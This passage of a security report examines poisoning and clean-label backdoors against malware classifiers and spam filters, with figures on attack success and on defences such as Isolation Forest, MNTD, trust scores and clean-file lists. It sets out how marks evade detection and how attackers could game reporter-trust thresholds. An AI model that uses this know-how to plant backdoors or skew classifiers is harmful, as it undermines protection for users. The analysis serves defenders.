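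An attacker has to upload real programs and can't directly set most of EMBER's features, because they are hashed. Severi and colleagues found 17 features that they could change independently, and wrote a tool to put marks into working Windows programs. Restricting the mark to these 17 features weakened the attack, but increasing the poisoned share of the training set to 2 percent restored most of its strength against the decision trees.

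They then marked 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs for each classifier and ran them in a sandbox, an isolated system for observing suspicious software. The tool couldn't mark some programs because they were too large. All the harmless programs it could mark kept their labels, while 61 to 66 percent of the malware still behaved maliciously. The ESET and Norton scanners didn't flag any harmless program because of the mark. Marking would break some of a criminal's malware, but the criminal could test each file before releasing it.

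The attack also worked on other file types. A PDF classifier trained on data that was 1.5 percent poisoned let through about 79 percent of marked malicious files, and an Android app classifier trained on data that was 2 percent poisoned let through about 57 percent.

### Why correct labels hide the poison

An analyst who inspected all 6,000 marked files would find only harmless programs labeled as harmless. Scanning them again with other engines would confirm the labels. Measuring the classifier's accuracy on ordinary files wouldn't reveal the attack either, because ordinary files rarely carry the mark.

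The classifier's association of the mark with harmless files is also reasonable given its training data. Suppose the mark occurs in 6,000 harmless training files and three malicious ones. Then 99.95 percent of the files that carry it are harmless, so the mark is good evidence until the attacker starts adding it to malware. The attacks on SpamBayes did the reverse, making the filter associate ordinary words with spam.

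A defender can still look for groups of files that are unusually similar. Severi and colleagues tried three methods on the 32 most important features. One searched for dense clusters, another for a group that stands out in a single direction (its "spectral signature"), and the third, Isolation Forest, for files that are easy to separate from the rest. The table gives results for the decision-tree classifier, with 6,000 marked files and a mark limited to the 17 changeable features.

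| Defence | Rare mark: marked files removed | Rare mark: marked malware passed | Blended mark: marked files removed | Blended mark: marked malware passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41% | 0 | 17% |
| Dense clusters | 3,825 | 26% | 1,607 | 16% |
| Spectral signatures | 962 | 29% | 328 | 21% |
| Isolation Forest | 6,000 | 1% | 204 | 16% |

Isolation Forest defeated the rare mark completely. It also discarded about 11,000 genuine harmless files (under 4 percent of them), a loss a company could probably accept. But it needed the reduced set of features, and found only about 1 percent of the poison when it used all of them.

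None of the methods dealt with the blended mark, which used values that hundreds or thousands of genuine programs already shared. This camouflage weakened the attack, as the classifier passed only 17 percent of the malware that carried the mark. Removing files can also make the attack more effective. When the spectral method discarded 45,000 harmless files along with 328 marked ones, the share of marked malware that got through rose from 17 to 21 percent.

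### A backdoor for one malware family

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, first showed that a newer defence, MNTD, could detect Severi and colleagues' blended attack. MNTD trains thousands of small classifiers, half of them clean and half with random backdoors, and then trains another classifier to tell the two kinds apart by how they respond to test inputs. It scored 0.919 against the attack, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

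Yang and colleagues then argued that a malware author has little reason to protect other people's malware. A backdoor that passes every marked file gives a defender more to find than one that works only for the author's own family. They therefore searched for a mark that minimises

*λ*₁ × (error on own malware) + *λ*₂ × (error on other malware) + *λ*₃ × (error on harmless files) + *λ*₄ × (size of the mark)

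All three errors refer to files that carry the mark. The author wants the verdict "harmless" for their own malware, "malicious" for other malware and "harmless" for harmless files. The four weights *λ* set the importance of each aim. The mark works only in combination with traits that the family's members share, so the paper compares it to a missing piece of a jigsaw puzzle.

The test used 149,534 Android apps from 2015 and 2016. About 100 apps, or 0.1 percent of the training set, were poison, all of them harmless and correctly labeled. Results varied among the ten malware families tested. With the mark, the classifier let through 93 percent of a family called Leadbolt and 9 percent of other malware. For Cussul the figures were 92 and 66 percent, which means its mark also protected many competitors. Cussul resembles other malware more closely, which makes it harder to single out. The classifier's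 score on ordinary files stayed within 0.003 of its value before the attack.

These figures came from changing the numbers that describe each app. Yang and colleagues also marked real apps by adding code taken from harmless ones, and repeated the test for three families. The classifier passed 79 to 93 percent of the protected family's marked apps, compared with 4 to 42 percent of other marked malware. Collecting the code took 144 hours, but an attacker could reuse it.

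MNTD scored at most 0.557 against the selective backdoors in the first tests, and about 0.52 against the ones in real apps. Three older defences also failed. One of them, STRIP, mixes a suspicious file's features with those of clean files and checks whether the verdict stays unusually constant. It scored 0.801 against an ordinary backdoor but below 0.5 against the selective ones. These defences assume that a trigger works on everything in a class, which isn't true of selective backdoors.

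A defender may already have other samples of the family, correctly labeled as malware. When the researchers added about two-thirds of a family's samples to the training data, the classifier still passed at least 88 percent of that family's marked malware. Limiting the attacker's knowledge weakened the attack more in some cases. When the attacker had access to only a tenth of the training data, the attack's success rate for one family, Tencentprotect, fell from 95 to 49 percent.

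Yang and colleagues suggested training classifiers on fewer family-specific features, which would make families harder to separate and selective backdoors harder to build, but they did not test this defence. They also split their apps at random rather than by date, so their experiments leave out the changes in malware that force companies to retrain.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Attackers have recently become more selective about which harmless files they mark. A classifier learns to rely on the mark mainly from harmless files that look like malware, because their other features don't account for the label.

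In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) poisoned 1 percent of samples from two EMBER collections. When they put rare marks on randomly chosen harmless files, classifiers labelled 78 percent of marked malware as harmless on the 2018 collection but only 16 percent on the 2024 one. When they marked the harmless files most similar to malware, the figures rose to 98 and 99 percent.

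Isolation Forest found all of the poison in those tests. Marks made of values that occur together in real files were much harder to find. On the 2024 collection, one such mark got 99 percent of marked malware past the classifier, while Isolation Forest caught about 10 percent of the poison. On the 2018 collection the figures were 79 and 1 percent. Severi and colleagues had found that stronger attacks were easier to detect, but a better choice of files seems to remove much of that trade-off. Accuracy on ordinary files stayed around 98 or 99 percent. But Utomo and colleagues only changed numbers in a table and didn't build the marks into working programs, so the real attack may be weaker.

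Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAMP*, worked with actual files and with detectors that read a program's raw bytes. Instead of searching for harmless programs that look like malware, they made some by doing the reverse of evasion. They added bytes that don't affect how a program runs until the current detector rated it as probably malicious, and then added the mark.

They then updated existing detectors on 32,000 files, of which 320 were poisoned. Averaged over five runs, a mark alone got 5 percent of malware past a detector called MalConv, and the full method got 73 percent past. The figure of more than 90 percent in the paper's summary describes the better runs. A sturdier version of the detector let through only 14 percent, up from 10. Combining the method with a more carefully designed mark from earlier work raised this to more than 99 percent. Accuracy on ordinary files changed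 very little.

Xin and colleagues also tested whether the labels would hold outside the laboratory. They sent VirusTotal 100 files made by each of two versions of the method, each with a comment identifying it as a synthetic research sample. The files averaged about 0.5 detections, and only 1 percent drew five or more, the level at which EMBER's 2024 edition counts a file as malware. When they built the added bytes from pieces of malware instead, 97 percent of the files reached that level and the backdoor didn't work. Independent labels therefore limit what an attacker can submit. The researchers checked that the altered programs still had a valid structure, but did not run them.

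Three defences against backdoors did little to stop the attack. STRIP failed again. Removing rarely used parts of the detector and retraining it on clean files reduced the share of marked malware that got through from 95 to 89 percent. A third method, which looks for examples the detector learns unusually quickly, found none of the 320 poisoned files because they were designed to be hard to learn. It also cut accuracy on ordinary files from 99 to 56 percent.

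Unlike a clean-label backdoor, the attack in *Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) aims to produce wrong labels. It inserts a small, well-known malicious file into a harmless Android app, which never uses the file. On average, 20 antivirus engines flagged the altered apps. The programs that turn apps into training data ignored the inserted file, so a classifier received an ordinary app labeled "malicious".

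Detection fell by 15 percent when such apps made up 1 percent of the training data and the researchers set the classifiers to raise few false alarms. In a much smaller attack, they made classifiers flag one chosen app without changing the app itself. They uploaded near-copies of it with some added code and got engines to flag the copies. Poisoning about six apps in a collection of 40,000 (0.015 percent) was enough, and some tests needed only five copies. Lan and colleagues found that defences designed for clean-label poisoning could make the classifier too inaccurate to use.

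This attack applies the doctored-file trick to machine learning. It also needs engines to recognise a piece of malware in a file that can't do any harm, as they did in the ATLAS case.

### How well the assumptions fit real companies

All these attacks require a company to train on files that strangers supply. Severi and colleagues argue that many do, because harmless software is so varied that no company can collect enough of it alone. Lan and colleagues assume only that somebody trains a classifier on files labeled by antivirus companies' main engines, not that the companies retrain those engines directly on VirusTotal uploads. Many academic researchers train classifiers this way, labeling files by how many engines flag them. Companies disclose much less about their training data, so an attack that works on a research collection may not reach a commercial product.

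The number of poisoned files needed is a bigger obstacle. Severi and colleagues estimate that a satisfactory commercial classifier needs tens to hundreds of millions of samples. Poisoning 1 percent of 50 million samples would take 500,000 files, and even the 0.1 percent in the Jigsaw Puzzle experiment would take 50,000. An attacker can produce the files by script, but McAfee noticed the ransomware mutants because so many arrived at once. Counting near-identical files only once would greatly reduce the effect, though it would not remove blended marks on otherwise different programs.

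A large training set may not protect a company as well as these percentages suggest. Work on language models has found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the training data. Most of the malware experiments vary the amount of poison in a training set of fixed size, so they can't show whether the same is true of malware classifiers.

The attack by Severi and colleagues also requires knowing which features the classifier uses, which they list as a limitation. Companies keep their features secret, but not always successfully. According to MITRE, Kaspersky researchers worked out the features of one of the company's models by reverse-engineering the software on the user's computer, and used them to get most of their altered malware past the model. This was evasion, not poisoning, but a poisoner could use the same knowledge. When Severi and colleagues used a substitute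 classifier, a fifth of the training data and a blended mark, their attack lowered the detection of marked malware by only about 11 percentage points at 1 percent poison, and by 40 at 4 percent.

Xin and colleagues don't need the detector's features, but they must submit thousands of versions of their files and read its numerical score for each. VirusTotal's verdicts are much less informative than these scores. An attacker could buy the product and test against it privately, but would still have to extract a score from it.

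An attack on a single app has the easiest requirements to meet. A handful of copies wouldn't stand out among the files VirusTotal receives, and the attacker doesn't have to add a mark to working malware or know what else is in the training data. If a classifier trained on those copies later flagged the original, it would look like an ordinary false positive to the app's developer.

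## Limits on what outside contributors can change

A large training set doesn't protect a company from an attacker who needs to change its verdict on only one mail campaign or one program. Mail providers and antivirus companies therefore also limit what each outsider can change. Each limit deprives them of some of the information they wanted from outsiders.

### Google's three measures

In the post disclosing the attempts on Gmail's filter, Bursztein also recommends three general ways to stop attackers from skewing a classifier, but doesn't say how strictly Gmail applies them.

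One defense is to sample the training data so that no small group of users or IP addresses supplies a large part of it. A company can cap the number of examples it takes from each user, or give each further report from the same user less weight. Suppose an account's second report counts half as much as its first, its third a third as much, and so on. An account that sends 100 reports then has about as much influence as five accounts that send one each.

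Capping the number of votes per account stops a spammer who has few accounts, but it also discards much of what the most diligent honest users report, and an attacker can get around it with more accounts. Even a cap of one vote a month, which is about as low as a cap can go, would allow enough votes for a spammer with as many accounts as Ramachandran and colleagues found. Bursztein writes that limits on how often anyone can test a company's systems likewise encourage attackers to create fake accounts and use hijacked computers, which they trade on black-market forums.

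A company can also compare a newly trained classifier with the one it will replace. In a "dark launch", both classify the same traffic, but the company acts only on the old one's results. Other options are to try the new classifier on a fraction of the traffic or on past data. If it lets through far more mail than the old one, something has probably gone wrong in training.

A retrained classifier should differ from the one it replaces, so somebody has to work out which differences are suspicious. A single spam campaign is easy to overlook, because a million messages are about 0.007 percent of the 14 billion that Gmail blocks in a day. An attacker can also avoid detection by making changes slowly. Suppose a company investigates only if the old and new classifiers disagree on more than 1 percent of mail, and an attacker shifts 0.5 percent at each weekly retraining. No weekly comparison would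 trigger an investigation, but after ten weeks the filter may misjudge 5 percent of mail. Comparing it with a much older version would reveal the drift, but also every legitimate change since then.

Bursztein also recommends a "golden dataset", a curated set of attacks and normal content that a new classifier must judge correctly before the company uses it. Attackers can't add to this set as long as employees, rather than user reports, supply its labels. But the test covers only the examples in the set. Nelson and colleagues' RONI defence for SpamBayes missed the focused attack for this reason, and a malware classifier with a backdoor would pass too, because its accuracy on ordinary files hardly changes. The set also goes out of date as attacks change, so employees have to keep labelling new examples, which is the work that user reports were supposed to save.

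Bursztein advises companies to guard against feedback weaponization by not letting reports lead directly to penalties. They should first assess whether the reports are authentic and combine them with other signals. They also shouldn't assume that whoever benefits from abuse is behind it, because Google had often seen attackers use fake activity to promote somebody else's legitimate content, either to hide their own or to get an innocent user penalised.

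A recent Gmail programme may make this advice harder to follow. Google planned to let qualifying US political committees avoid Gmail's usual spam filtering from September 8, 2026, if they met its verification and security requirements and kept their spam rate below 0.3 percent (Horne, 2026). Without that filtering, users' complaints matter more. A candidate's opponents can join the candidate's mailing list, and 300 spam reports from them on a mailing to 100,000 people would bring the rate to the limit, unless Google discounts those reports.

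### How a reporter earns trust

A provider that can't stop spammers from getting accounts can still judge each account by its past reports. Zheleva and colleagues published a detailed method for this. Their system works alongside an ordinary filter and uses "spam" reports from people who have reported accurately before to try to catch campaigns the filter missed.

Every user has a trust score *T* between 0 and 1, and new users start at 0. The provider chooses the first trusted users from its records, or starts with its own staff if it has none. A user's reports count only if *T* is above a threshold *θ*. When trusted users report near-identical messages, the system adds up their scores and treats all similar messages as spam if the total exceeds a second threshold *s*.

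If a user was among the first to report a campaign that the trusted users then confirm as spam, the user's score rises:

*T*(new) = *T* + *α*(1 − *T*)

If a user marks a confirmed spam campaign as "not spam", the score falls:

*T*(new) = *T* − *βT*

A reward closes a fraction *α* of the gap between the user's score and 1, and a penalty removes a fraction *β* of the score, where *α* and *β* are fixed rates between 0 and 1. A user can earn only one reward in each period, such as a day, but receives a penalty for every wrong report. With a low *α* and a high *β*, users gain trust slowly and lose it quickly. Users never see their scores.

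Zheleva and colleagues warn against simply rewarding whoever reports first, because spammers know about their own campaigns before anyone else and could report them first to collect the reward. They suggest rewarding a random selection of the early reporters instead, although their own tests on real data used the simpler rule.

The formulas give the shortest time in which a new account can gain influence. After *n* days with a reward on each, its score is

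*T* = 1 − (1 − *α*)ⁿ

so the number of days it needs to reach the threshold is

*n* ≥ log(1 − *θ*) / log(1 − *α*)

With *α* = 0.1 and *θ* = 0.5, the result is 6.6, so the account needs seven days of good behaviour. Its score is 0.10 after one day, 0.47 after six and 0.52 after seven. Suppose the system then catches it casting a false "not spam" vote. If *β* is 0.5, the score drops to 0.26, and the account needs four more good days to recover. If *β* is 0.9, the score drops to 0.05, and recovery takes seven days, the same as for a new account.

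The attacker also needs enough accounts to push a campaign's total over *s*:

*m* ≥ *s* / *θ*

If *s* is 50, this comes to 100 accounts that have just reached a score of 0.5. An attacker who waits until the 22nd day, when each account has a score of 0.90, would need only 56. The attacker can prepare all the accounts at the same time, so preparing 100 takes no longer than preparing one.

### The trade-off in real reports

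Zheleva and colleagues tested the method on the 30 days of reports from their unnamed provider. They built a group of 34,803 trusted users, fewer than 1 percent of the provider's accounts. On an average day, 43.8 percent of the spam campaigns that had got past the provider's filter drew a report from at least one member of this group. The trusted users also reported faster, sending 92 percent of their reports within a day of receiving the spam, compared with 83.5 percent for other users.

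The figure of 43.8 percent assumes that one trusted report is enough to block a campaign. It fell considerably when the system required more, because even reliable users report only occasionally. The usual setting for *s* was much stricter, at 0.2 percent of the number of trusted users, which would be about 70 for the group of 34,803. This setting was meant to keep the probability of blocking a legitimate campaign below 1 percent. But the provider's 800 or so clearly identified spam campaigns a day drew about 15,000 reports from trusted and untrusted users combined, an average of 19 each, so only unusually large campaigns could have reached 70.

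In the tests by Zheleva and colleagues, *α* and *θ* were both 0.3, so a new account reached the threshold with one reward. About 230 such accounts could have blocked a company's newsletter, while honest users would rarely have blocked an ordinary spam campaign. Zheleva and colleagues chose these values for data that they believed contained no attackers, and they recommend a lower *α* for real use. They thought personal mail was fairly safe, because an attacker would have to report a near copy of the same message. Newsletters are more exposed, since some honest subscribers report them as spam anyway.

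Once a newsletter is blocked in this way, the system classifies it as confirmed spam and lowers the trust it assigns to subscribers who correctly mark it "not spam". Zheleva and colleagues suggest reducing this harm by penalising "not spam" votes only for a limited time after the system identifies a campaign.

### Simulated attackers and real ones

Since their real data contained no known attackers, Zheleva and colleagues also simulated a service with 1,000 users, 15 percent of them malicious. The malicious users made up half of each day's reporters. They were 70 percent likely to send a false "not spam" report and 30 percent likely to report spam correctly. For honest users, the figures were 20 and 80 percent. The trust threshold was 0.9.

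In each cell of the table, the first figure is the percentage of the trusted group who were malicious, and the second is the percentage of all honest users who belonged to that group.

| Reward rate | Penalty rate 0.1 | Penalty rate 0.5 | Penalty rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 / 99 | 0 / 83 | 0 / 78 |
| 0.3 | 13 / 100 | 5 / 95 | 4 / 93 |
| 0.5 | 14 / 100 | 10 / 97 | 8 / 96 |

Strict settings kept out every malicious user, but also 22 percent of honest users, who lost nine-tenths of their trust each time they voted "not spam" by mistake. The mildest penalty let in 99 or 100 percent of honest users at every reward rate, but it also let in the most attackers. Zheleva and colleagues concluded that the damage stays within reasonable limits unless malicious users hold most of a provider's accounts.

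Attackers can cast most of the votes while controlling far fewer than half of the accounts, because so few people report anything. The simulation allowed for this by making half of the daily reporters malicious. The known attackers probably never came close to controlling a majority of accounts. Microsoft alleged that the Hotmail defendants had opened millions of accounts, and Ramachandran and colleagues counted 1.1 million suspect accounts at what was probably Yahoo Mail, but both services were far larger than that.

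The attackers in Zheleva and colleagues' study were less patient than real ones might be, since most of their reports exposed them. When the attackers always reported correctly, they entered the trusted group even under the strictest settings, although they remained below 20 percent of it. Even a much smaller share could be enough to block a newsletter, which takes 230 accounts, because 1 percent of a group of 34,803 is 348.

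The scarcity of rewards limits how quickly a spammer can make a huge number of accounts trusted. If the provider gives one reward for each of 800 confirmed campaigns a day, and an account needs seven to become trusted, a spammer who won every reward would need about 26 years to make all 1.1 million accounts trusted. But the spammer needs only a few hundred trusted accounts. A hijacked account may already be trusted because its owner earned that trust honestly, and the system would penalise it only after it had voted.

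Spammers like those at Hotmail, who want to get mail out of the spam folder, can't directly exploit the published system, because it uses "not spam" votes only to lower the voter's score. If a provider also counted "not spam" votes from people with a good record of reporting spam, as Zheleva and colleagues proposed, the penalty would miss some false votes. The system confirms a campaign as spam only when trusted users report it from their inboxes, so if the filter has already caught every copy, nobody reports it, and false "not spam" votes don't lower the voter's score. The provider could treat the filter's own verdict as confirmation, but then it would penalise everyone who corrects the filter. Clustering accounts that vote alike, as Ramachandran and colleagues did, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the voters' records.

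### Cloudmark's system

Cloudmark, which sells spam filtering, was already running a trust system of this kind when Zheleva and colleagues wrote their paper. Its co-founder Vipul Ved Prakash had released an open-source forerunner, Vipul's Razor, in 1998, and he and Adam O'Donnell described the commercial version in 2005. According to Cloudmark's white paper *Reputation Based Approach for Efficient Filtration of Spam*, the service filtered mail for about 180 million people.

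When a user reports a message, the software reduces it to fingerprints of 14 to 20 bytes, designed to stay the same when a spammer makes small changes, and sends them to Cloudmark. The Trust Evaluation System then calculates a confidence level that each fingerprint belongs to spam, based on how trusted each reporter is and whether they blocked or unblocked the message. If the confidence is high enough, the fingerprint goes into a catalogue, and every user's software blocks matching mail.

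New users start with no trust. At launch, only a few hand-picked people had any, and others earned it by agreeing with them. One of the early reporters of each confirmed fingerprint gets a small reward, and penalties are larger than rewards. Unlike the published system of Zheleva and colleagues, this system counts "not spam" votes. If trusted users unblock a message, its fingerprint can drop out of the catalogue within seconds.

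Cloudmark says that attackers most commonly use false "not spam" votes to try to unblock their mail before sending it to the general public. They first have to earn trust by correctly reporting other people's spam for a long time. When they then vote for their own mail, other trusted users disagree and the accounts lose that trust. Cloudmark therefore argues that one or a few trusted accounts can do only negligible damage. It gives no figures on attacks and doesn't discuss a spammer who hijacks thousands of accounts whose owners have already earned trust.

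Soon after the launch, Cloudmark noticed some fingerprints kept moving in and out of the catalogue. Most belonged to newsletters that some people wanted and others didn't. The system now marks such fingerprints as contested, and the user's software decides by other means. This prevents a small majority from blocking a newsletter for everyone. It may also make things easier for spammers, who need only enough disagreement among trusted users, not a majority, to get a campaign marked as contested. Cloudmark says the level of disagreement is very low, so an unusual amount might attract attention.

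Microsoft polls an invited panel of Hotmail users, so no one can volunteer to vote. Adobe's guide for email marketers, *Microsoft (Hotmail, Outlook, Windows Live, etc.)*, lists these trusted users among the factors that Microsoft considers. A spammer could still hijack a panel member's account, but would have to find one first. But the panel sees only a sample of mail, so a small spam campaign may never reach a member.

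### Lists of clean files

Antivirus companies can't easily keep a record for each uploader. Anyone can send VirusTotal a file, and whoever sent Microsoft doctored files in 2013 used Tor. The companies have therefore concentrated on preventing false detections of known good programs, mainly by testing each new signature against a collection of clean files.

In *IEEE clean file metadata exchange*, Kennedy of Symantec and Muttik of McAfee write that security companies spend at least as much engineering time on reducing false positives as on detecting malware. They describe a shared database, run under the engineering association IEEE, to which software developers submit information about their programs but not the programs themselves. The database passes this information to the participating antivirus companies, so developers don't have to contact each one separately.

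Attackers also have reason to target a shared list of clean files, because a malicious program on it could get past many scanners at once. Kennedy and Muttik therefore designed the exchange to record who supplied each entry, so that companies could raise or lower their trust in a supplier. The list also has to keep up with new releases. Kaspersky's false alarms of 2012 began when the owners of Steam and two other programs released updates.

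In 2015 VirusTotal started its own version, called "trusted source", for large software companies. VirusTotal marks the files they submit, tells an antivirus company when its engine flags one, and leaves that detection out of the count at the top of the report. It also tags the file when passing it to antivirus companies, so they can ignore mistaken detections instead of adding to a "snowball effect". In the invented cascade of 20 engines, the first mistake would not have counted, so it would not have triggered the copying rules. Microsoft was the only participant in the first week, and antivirus companies fixed over 6,000 false positives on its files.

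The tag protects the genuine file, but a doctored copy has a different hash and no tag. A company could still carelessly use the copy to build a detection that also flags the genuine file. It would learn of the mistake once VirusTotal scanned the genuine file, perhaps before many customers had scanned it.

The project was meant for very large developers and left out makers of adware and other potentially unwanted programs. Smaller developers have more trouble getting antivirus companies to respond, as VirusTotal (2018) acknowledged in an overview of a later service that lets publishers upload their own files for repeated scanning. Few of these developers employ anyone to deal with false positives, so programmers or support staff have to do it. An attack on a single small app, like the one Lan and colleagues tested, would affect these smaller developers.

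### VirusTotal's rules for contributors

VirusTotal announced in *Maintaining a healthy community* (May 2016) that scanner companies had to add their scanners to its public site to receive other engines' results through its programming interface. New scanners also needed a certification or independent reviews that followed the practices of AMTSO, an association that sets standards for testing antivirus products. In August, AMTSO published guidance for VirusTotal and similar services, *Recommendations when including detection technologies in multi-scanner services* (2016).

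VirusTotal also repeated an existing rule that companies should not automatically use its data as their main reason to block a file or write a signature. Antivirus companies should examine files themselves before copying one another's detections, as ESET proposed in 2010. This would have stopped Kaspersky's ten fake detections from spreading.

The new requirements had more to do with fairness than with poisoning. The Register (2016) reported that security start-ups had increasingly been using VirusTotal's data without contributing to it. A Trend Micro executive quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *VirusTotal Changes T&Cs to Stop Abuses* said that some small companies used the data in place of their own signatures and advertised their products as superior because they didn't have signatures. The rules removed some of the companies most likely to copy mistakes, since a company that does no detection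 itself can't notice them.

The rule against copying is harder to enforce. It forbids companies to use the data "automatically as the primary indicator" but lets them use it as a secondary one, and VirusTotal can't see why an engine started to flag a file. When Zhu and colleagues began their measurements two years later, some engines still seemed to follow others, although part of this may have been coincidence. The rules also apply only to the companies that receive verdicts, and as of 2026 VirusTotal still lets anyone submit a file.

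In October 2025 VirusTotal (2025) reaffirmed the 2016 policy and left security companies that contribute no detections out of its new price list. Companies that contribute an engine can get a free "feed of blindspots". Judging by its name, the feed probably lists files that other engines flag and the company's own engine misses. If so, it would help companies find malware they had overlooked, but a careless company could add a detection for every file on the list.

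Independent tests can discourage companies from copying their competitors' false detections. Kalkuhl complained in 2010 that magazines marked products down for correctly passing harmless files that competitors flagged. AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test September 2025* (2025) instead counts how often a product flags files from a clean collection. The score drops only after more than ten false alarms, regardless of how many people use the affected programs. A company that copies many mistakes would probably lose points, but one false detection of a targeted app would not change its score.

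### What AVG and Microsoft changed

AVG set up filters to screen out doctored files and improved its detection engine, and the waves of bad samples stopped. *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, iTnews' reprint of a 2015 Reuters story, reports that companies also became less willing to accept a competitor's verdict "as gospel". Security executives said that false positives had become much less of a problem, partly as a result.

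Batchelder and Jia reported that Microsoft's automatic systems now tried to recognise doctored clean files and gave them only static signatures, which Microsoft had also made much harder to fool. Such a signature blocks the doctored copy but not the original. However, if the systems mistake real malware for a doctored clean file, they detect only that version and miss the variants that a broader signature would have caught.

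Microsoft also wanted companies that shared samples to say where they had found them. It had never seen any of the doctored files from the two waves on a customer's computer, so a truthful statement of origin would have exposed them. Attackers could respond by sending false reports from computers they control to make a file appear to be in use. Microsoft started looking for anomalies in such reports, which antivirus companies call telemetry.

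It made further changes to its automation and helped set up a working group with other companies, but the doctored file of December 2013 still got through.

### The cost of distrusting newcomers

All of these limits work partly by making a company wait before it acts on a report or sample. A new reporter must build a record, and a new file must appear on a customer's computer or pass through another company's analysis. The wait can also delay protection against real attacks, because new attacks often reach newcomers first and new malware, like a planted file, is rare at first.

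Relying on trusted reporters can slow a spam filter's response. Suppose 1,000 people an hour report a new campaign, at a steady rate, and ten of them are trusted. A filter that counts every report and blocks a campaign after 100 would act within six minutes. One that waits for ten trusted reports would take an hour, and Hearn considered three minutes too slow. Acting on a single trusted report would cut the wait to about six minutes, but an attacker would then need only one trusted account.

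Cloudmark argues that trust makes a filter faster because it rewards people who report early and correctly, and a few reports from them soon become reliable. Measurements by Zheleva and colleagues support this, as their trusted users reported sooner than others. But trust helps only with campaigns that reach those users. Cloudmark says that filters trained by experts miss spam in languages the experts don't understand. A trusted group drawn mostly from one country would have the same weakness.

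Ignoring anonymous sources has a similar drawback. Batchelder and Jia studied the computers, about one in 100,000, that sent Microsoft telemetry through Tor. These seemed to be infected four times as often as ordinary users' computers and sent junk telemetry at a tenth of the usual rate. The researchers found no faked reports from these computers. If Microsoft had ignored all Tor telemetry, it would have lost some of its most useful reports.

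Mail providers can now also check many more reports instead of discounting them. Besides the language model that reviews reported spam for Gmail, Wen describes a second model that evaluates hundreds of signals as soon as a risky message is flagged. If a new account reports an obvious fake invoice, a model can confirm the report from the message itself, so the account's lack of history matters less. Such checks work less well for newsletters and sales mail, because the text doesn't show whether the recipient asked for the message.
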